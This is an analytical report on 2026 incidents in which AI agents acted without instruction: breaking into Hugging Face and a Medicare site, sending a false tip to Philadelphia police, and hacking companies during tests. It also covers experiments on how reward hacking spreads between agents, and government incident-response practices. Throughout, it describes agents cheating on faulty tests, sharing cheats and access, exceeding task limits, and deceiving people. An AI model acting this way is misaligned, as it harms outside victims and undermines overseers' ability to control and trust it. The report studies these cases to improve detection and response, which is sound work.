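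In these accounts, the agents shared information, passwords and access with one another, but not copies of a model. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents will act without instruction, but it provides little evidence about whether they would copy themselves.

One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained that the outside investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a pattern, or what else the agents might have done in slightly different circumstances. Another objected that OpenAI could redact the findings. METR reports these limits and says that a statement at the front of the report would disclose any important redaction it disagreed with.

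METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies besides the cases at Anthropic and Meta, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These counts cannot show how common the behaviour is, because they depend on what companies notice and disclose, and nobody has published the number of runs without an incident.

### How cheating spreads from one agent to another

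The Hugging Face agents copied one another, but an incident cannot show how much difference this made. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, directly tested the effect of copying in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could hand in correct code anyway, report the fault, or write code that passed by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work.

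When Vaid added a sentence explaining that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated without having seen anyone else do so, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. The agents seem to have assumed that cheating was permitted because the system would accept the result.

Rejecting the cheats did not prevent all further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to get past the faulty test.

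Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of the rise may have had a cause other than seeing neighbours cheat, because in a separate experiment agents also cheated more after watching six honest teammates fail.

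Warnings worked better than rejection. When honest agents in the network pointed out the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In a smaller team experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after a second. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating after one warning.

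In these experiments, agents were inclined to break a rule when others appeared to get away with it. The experiments involved no harm or attempt to gain power, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The habit also faded easily. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared, and in the networks none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

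Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result doesn't show that Anthropic's models are generally better.

### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, the agents in these cases broke rules to finish a task, and better engineering would fix the problem. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face break-in to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls the behaviour in the British test "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

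The best evidence for this reading comes from OpenAI's experiments after the incident. When it gave its models the instructions and software from its public coding product, their tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym fell by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in them, but they suggest that the worst behaviour depends heavily on how a company sets up its agents.

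OpenAI also found a plausible cause in training, where it had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour. For example, it told one agent to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and the training system rewarded it for succeeding. A developer that knows about such cases can stop rewarding the behaviour.

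The other reading is that the incidents are an early form of the threat people have warned about. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". A reader of METR's findings noted that people had long predicted that capable agents would ruthlessly pursue fairly uninteresting goals.

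This reading can still be right even if the agents only wanted to pass a test. Omohundro's chess-playing robot had an equally ordinary goal, and he expected it to seek resources and break into other machines, as the Hugging Face agents did. But he also expected it to resist being switched off, and there is little sign of that so far. According to METR, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, some of the remaining agents reported the loss to the message board or waited.

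There are also reasons to doubt the engineering will be easy. OpenAI says its training runs are too large for it to ensure that every task has a proper solution. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, and companies want agents that can work for longer. The behaviour can also continue after the compromised software is replaced. OpenAI replaced its software store in early July, but the agents that built the next message board ran on a model that had been in training while the previous board existed.

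A hundredfold improvement might not be enough either, if agents can see one another's work. If 1% of agents in a test would break into outside systems, a run of 20,000 agents would include 200 of them. A hundredfold reduction would leave two, and a single agent started the main message board in July.

The first reading better explains why these incidents happened. Nearly all the evidence about motive suggests that the agents were trying to complete tasks or score well, and none of it shows an agent pursuing power for its own sake. The first reading is much less convincing as a forecast that the incidents will stop, because the fixes are new and the agents keep getting more capable.

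### What would separate the two readings

The most useful observation would be what an agent does with unauthorised access once it no longer helps with its task. Agents that break rules only to finish a task should stop using the access afterwards and let people revoke it, whereas if agents have a more general tendency to gain and keep power, some should hold on to it.

Researchers could test whether agents act and spread without instruction by giving them tasks they can solve within clearly stated limits, along with a decoy route to extra computers or passwords. After the agents finished, the researchers would leave them running and then try to remove any access the agents had taken.

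| Situation | If the problem is task-driven | If it is an early form of the threat | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is solvable and the limits are clear | Agents rarely take extra access | Some agents take it anyway | Some agents in the British test broke out of scope with a solvable task, but AISI had not spelled out the limits |
| The task is finished | Agents stop using the access | Agents keep it or pass it on | Very little, because an agent's run normally ends when it submits its work |
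| People remove the access | Agents accept the loss | Agents hide it or try to regain it | Some agents at Hugging Face reported the loss or waited |

The middle row is the hardest to judge from the July records. Some agents at OpenAI left scripts that would send information to the message board after their runs had ended, when it could no longer help them with their own tasks. But these agents were still helping others cheat on the same test, so the scripts are weak evidence of any wider aim.

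Developers would need to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models after fixing the known problems in training. If more capable models took extra access less and less often, the engineering reading would look right. If the rate stopped falling, or rose with capability, the case for treating the 2026 incidents as early warnings would be stronger.

A reassuring result would be weaker evidence than an alarming one, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Researchers would also want to read the agents' reasoning to see why they gave up the access. OpenAI has restricted access to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and METR could not run experiments on it. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and outside researchers could start with that model.

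## Whether institutions can respond in time

In the summer of 2026, companies and governments had to deal with real control incidents, mostly without rules written for such cases. None of the incidents did much harm, and no government had to shut down a data centre or network. Even so, they are the best evidence so far of how quickly people notice that an agent has acted without instruction, tell those affected and stop the agent.

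### Rehearsals before the incidents

In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first exercise on AI security incidents, with more than 50 experts. According to SecurityWeek, it focused on incidents that endangered an AI system, other systems that depended on it, or the information they held. It was therefore poor practice for responding to an AI agent that attacks somebody else.

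RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise simulated an attack by AI. Smith and colleagues ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. The two-hour exercise was designed for 10 to 16 players, who needed no preparation and played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first of two turns, players heard about an unexplained cyberattack on cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. In the second, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories around the world. The agents did not communicate, and their goals were unknown.

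The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed, and found they had almost nothing ready. They said the United States "had not done the thinking or built the capabilities" to find compromised machines and shut them down. All four groups wanted to counterattack but didn't know how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using an electromagnetic pulse. All four also wanted a private channel to China set up in advance. The two groups that discussed the public could not agree on what to ask of people. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy machines the response depended on.

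A game like this is better for learning what people think they lack than for testing whether having it would help. The players had no plan to try out, and no real company or power station had to carry out their decisions. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the last run. The third run had one official and nine junior analysts among its 12 players. The second turn began with agents loose all over the world, which made a good outcome unlikely whatever anyone advised.

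RAND may give future players some of what these players lacked, such as a fast way to identify the attacker. If the better-equipped players did no better, that would be evidence against the value of preparation.

The players' worry about attribution now looks justified. After the July break-in, OpenAI took five days to confirm that its agents were responsible. In the game, the United States might have started moving against China in that time.

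### How long people took to notice and disclose the incidents

Accounts of the 2026 incidents often give three delays, which measure different things: 72 days for Anthropic, 84 days for OpenAI and about four months for Google. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* gives all three figures, and statements by the companies and governments broadly support them.

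On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model was inventing and performing tasks on random web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the incident. OpenAI first emailed the agency that runs an Australian government website 84 days after an agent breached the site. Google took four months to confirm publicly that its Gemini model had broken into three companies.

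| Incident | When it happened | Developer knew | Victim heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare statistics site | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | 24 September |
| Claude, Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (81 days) | 9 October |
| Gemini, three companies | May | Late July at the latest | No date given | 18 September (about four months) |

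The Philadelphia dates come from the police, as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The Australian dates are in local time. The delay between the breach and the email was about 83 days. The usual figure of 84 uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email.

Google's delay in telling the public is the hardest to judge. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular, the security firm running the tests, told the AI developers about the breaches in late July. Google says it made sure the three hacked companies knew. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need to tell the public because its safety checks had worked and Gemini had stopped by itself. That is a weak reason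 for silence, since other developers using similar tests could have learned from what went wrong.

#### The Medicare breach

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them in a timeline. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it hacked the site and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs.

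Four weeks later, at 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email.

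OpenAI said that it had spent the four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Altman accepted that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here". A minister admitted that the agency could also manage its inbox better, and added that it attracted hoaxes. The email described a "security vulnerability", so somebody skimming it could have missed that an AI agent had hacked a government.

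#### What the victims noticed

Most of the known victims didn't detect the agents themselves. Philadelphia's police website marked the false tip as spam, so no detective saw it, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered an inquiry into why government systems had missed the Medicare breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the organisations Anthropic's models broke into didn't notice until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found those cases by searching more than 141,000 test runs.

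Hugging Face noticed the attack and recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. OpenAI missed it for several days, even though it could read its agents' reasoning. So an outside organisation with good records can sometimes catch what a developer with much better information overlooks.

Companies disclosed some incidents only after outsiders drew attention to them. Google confirmed the Gemini breaches after The Wall Street Journal reported them, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident after a researcher resigned over safety. But Anthropic and OpenAI also found several cases by searching their own records and reported them. Nobody knows how many remain undisclosed, though some AI company researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing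 for frontier AI systems*.

### The ten US practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten practices for managing incidents in "super intelligence" training and evaluation. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence", and it covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still using the old name in December.

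In an emergency, an "SI control incident" might involve a fairly ordinary coding agent, but a foreign official warned about super intelligence could think something far worse had happened.

The National Law Review defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. Lying to the police presumably broke an implicit limit, although people could argue about whether one unread tip was "significant".

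A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might find a way onto the internet just before a monitor stops it. The agencies distinguish control incidents and near-misses, where the AI system is the source of the problem, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system is the target. An event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, as the one at Hugging Face was.

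The practices cover five stages. The table pairs each stage with an event from 2026 to which the advice would have applied.

| Stage | Main advice | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Prepare** (practices 1 and 2) | Restrict access, expect agents to find any gap, and start only when senior leaders accept the risk | Test machines that should have been isolated could reach the internet |
| **Detect** (3 and 4) | Monitor the model, its software, the computer and the network, and keep agents away from the monitors | OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face |
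| **Respond** (5 and 6) | Preserve evidence, shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones | OpenAI's staff on call saw no need to stop the test on 27 June |
| **Recover** (7) | Check that the new controls would have caught the incident before restarting | Agents built a new message board a day after OpenAI resumed testing |
| **Report** (8 to 10) | Tell the people affected, the government and, where appropriate, the public | Australia waited 83 days for an email |

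The agencies wrote the advice after these events, so it fits them well, but it might not have prevented all of them. One way to follow practice 7 is to replay the original incident against the new controls. But OpenAI's agents built their second message board by a different method, so replaying the first incident might not have exposed the problem. The advice to shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones would probably have helped more, because it would have given the staff on call a reason to stop the test in June.

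#### Who watches the agents

The agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because there is too much material for people to read. At one minute per run, one person working full time would need more than 8,000 years to check a billion runs. People can still read a sample, investigate alarms and test whether an agent can fool the monitors.

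The agencies also recommend independent auditors. Critics say that OpenAI and Anthropic already depend too much on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies don't hire established cybersecurity firms. Those firms know more about investigating break-ins but probably less about why an agent decided to attempt one, and an investigation like the one at OpenAI needs both kinds of knowledge.

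#### What the practices offer victims

An executive at the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar that the practices mainly address organisations that train or test agents. The executive writes that about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and that none of those victims was doing either. The practices ask developers to notify victims and share timelines with them, but don't explain how a police force should prepare for somebody else's agent reaching its systems.

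The article recommends that potential victims keep their own logs, store them where the agents can't reach them, and retain them for longer. Organisations typically delete logs after 90 days. If Services Australia had done so, it would have lost its records of the breach about a week after OpenAI's email arrived, and staff took five days just to confirm the flaw. Mitiga presumably has a commercial interest in such advice, but Hugging Face's success in reconstructing the attack supports it.

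A hospital whose records an agent has deleted needs help whether or not someone hijacked the agent, and it may not know for weeks whether someone did. Leaving hijacked agents out of the definition of a control incident makes sense for studying why agents misbehave, but less sense for organizing a response.

#### NIST's plan to revise its main guide

The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company took reasonable care. That could matter in lawsuits like those OpenAI already faces.

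NIST also plans to update Special Publication 800-61, its core guide to responding to computer incidents. MeriTalk reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST has set no deadlines.

The plan follows a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, who warned that agents may fail faster than people can react. They also said that isolating one computer may not stop an agent with access to many services, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce an incident because the same system can behave differently the next time, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The White House had asked for this work in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the Action Plan's instruction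 to add AI to existing incident-response doctrine. More than a year later, the government has some advice on agents but does not yet have a revised standard.

### Duties to report and powers to respond

The new laws in the United States are mostly about reporting incidents, not responding to them.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's** Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Fines for breaking the rules |
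| **New York's** RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Fines for breaking the rules |
| **The EU's** AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Fines, and orders to restrict or recall a model |

The EU comes closest to having the power to respond, because the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market. That could stop a dangerous product from spreading further, but it would do little about copies on hijacked computers or a model that a company outside Europe uses only internally.

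California's reporting duty covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It can also cover a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach and the false police tip would probably both fall outside the law. A US Senate bill would require big AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The bill would cover fewer companies than California's law but could include incidents that hurt nobody.

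Even a strict deadline can only shorten the time between a company's discovery and its report. If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia within 72 hours of recording the breach, Services Australia would have heard after 57 days instead of 83. The company hadn't noticed the breach for the first 54 of those days.

China has done more to put AI into its general emergency planning. It added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan in February 2025, and that September a national standards committee added an advisory guide to emergency response for generative AI services. Zhang and colleagues describe the Chinese framework as having four phases (prevention, warning, response and recovery) and say that concrete mechanisms for the first two are still under development. Those two phases would have mattered most in the 2026 incidents, because the main failure was that nobody noticed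 in time. Chinese officials can use the plan as a starting point in an AI emergency, but it hasn't yet been tested in a serious one.

### What officials and companies did after the incidents

The UK AI Security Institute made one of the quickest documented fixes. After its own agents targeted real people in July, it paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designed them. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could then resume most of its work, although some improvements were unfinished. The institute had help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and was fixing its own tests, which is much easier than changing how an industry behaves.

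Australia set up a taskforce to review how the government handles AI incidents and whether anyone had broken the law over Medicare. Its findings will inform AI legislation planned for 2027. OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour six days after its email to Services Australia. According to Tom's Hardware, the framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", though the company aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Announcing a security flaw before anyone has fixed it invites other attackers, which is a reason for some delay in going public but shouldn't delay a private call to the victim.

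Anthropic briefed the White House about cases involving government agencies and notified each agency, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). The White House had already finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well AI models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House accord of September, which Trump called "morally binding", is also voluntary. Tests and audits may prevent some incidents, but neither agreement establishes who would act if an agent escaped.

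Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also planning privately for what might follow a major incident, according to an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan. They expect it to be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios it would happen within six to twelve months.

The executives seem to be preparing mainly for the political consequences. They expect a public revolt and are focusing on educating members of Congress who might legislate afterwards. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of possible scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable.

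Axios relied heavily on unnamed insiders, and companies may have technical plans that they didn't mention. It would still be worrying if a company that expected its industry to cause a blackout had prepared a briefing for Congress but no way for the power company to reach it at night. Governments could ask companies now for any technical plans and for emergency phone numbers.

### Whether more capacity would have helped

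The Medicare breach shows which improvements would save the most time. The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Suppose the agent had instead started a population of rogue copies that doubled every week, a rate invented for the example.

| | Days to notice | Days to tell the victim | Days to reach the prime minister's office | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 54 | 29 | 9 | About 9,000-fold |
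| Fast reporting and escalation | 54 | 1 | 1 | 256-fold |
| Fast detection as well | 7 | 1 | 1 | About 2.4-fold |

Hotlines and reporting deadlines would help, but the government would still face 256 times as many copies as at the start. Faster detection would make a response far more manageable, but it would be harder to achieve because somebody has to recognise one bad run among a huge number of harmless ones.

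Sceptics can point out that these were easy cases. METR found little sign that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were trying to hide from people, and the developers had records of the agents' actions. A more capable AI might leave fewer traces, or wait until it could do more damage. Institutions also learn slowly. The US practices appeared three months after the Hugging Face break-in, and companies released more capable models in the meantime. If agents improve faster than officials can revise their guidance, that guidance may always be based on incidents involving less capable agents.

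But many of the delays had ordinary causes. Test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, nobody stopped a test after an alarm, and an agency read its security emails once a day. None of these failures required an unusually clever AI, and people know how to fix them. The UK AI Security Institute dealt with comparable problems in about two months.

The record therefore supports building more capacity, starting with detection. It gives much less reason for confidence that institutions could respond in time to an AI that hides well, because nobody has had to find one in a real emergency. METR's test of Anthropic's monitors suggests current defences would struggle against one, although the test used a person with inside access rather than an AI.

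Companies could test how quickly they respond by holding unannounced drills. A trusted team would start a harmless simulated escape, and the company would measure how long its staff took to notice, warn the right outsiders and shut down the last copy. If that time fell from weeks to hours, and stayed low as the simulated agents got better at hiding, it would be good evidence that preparation works. If companies kept failing after several rounds of improvements, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.
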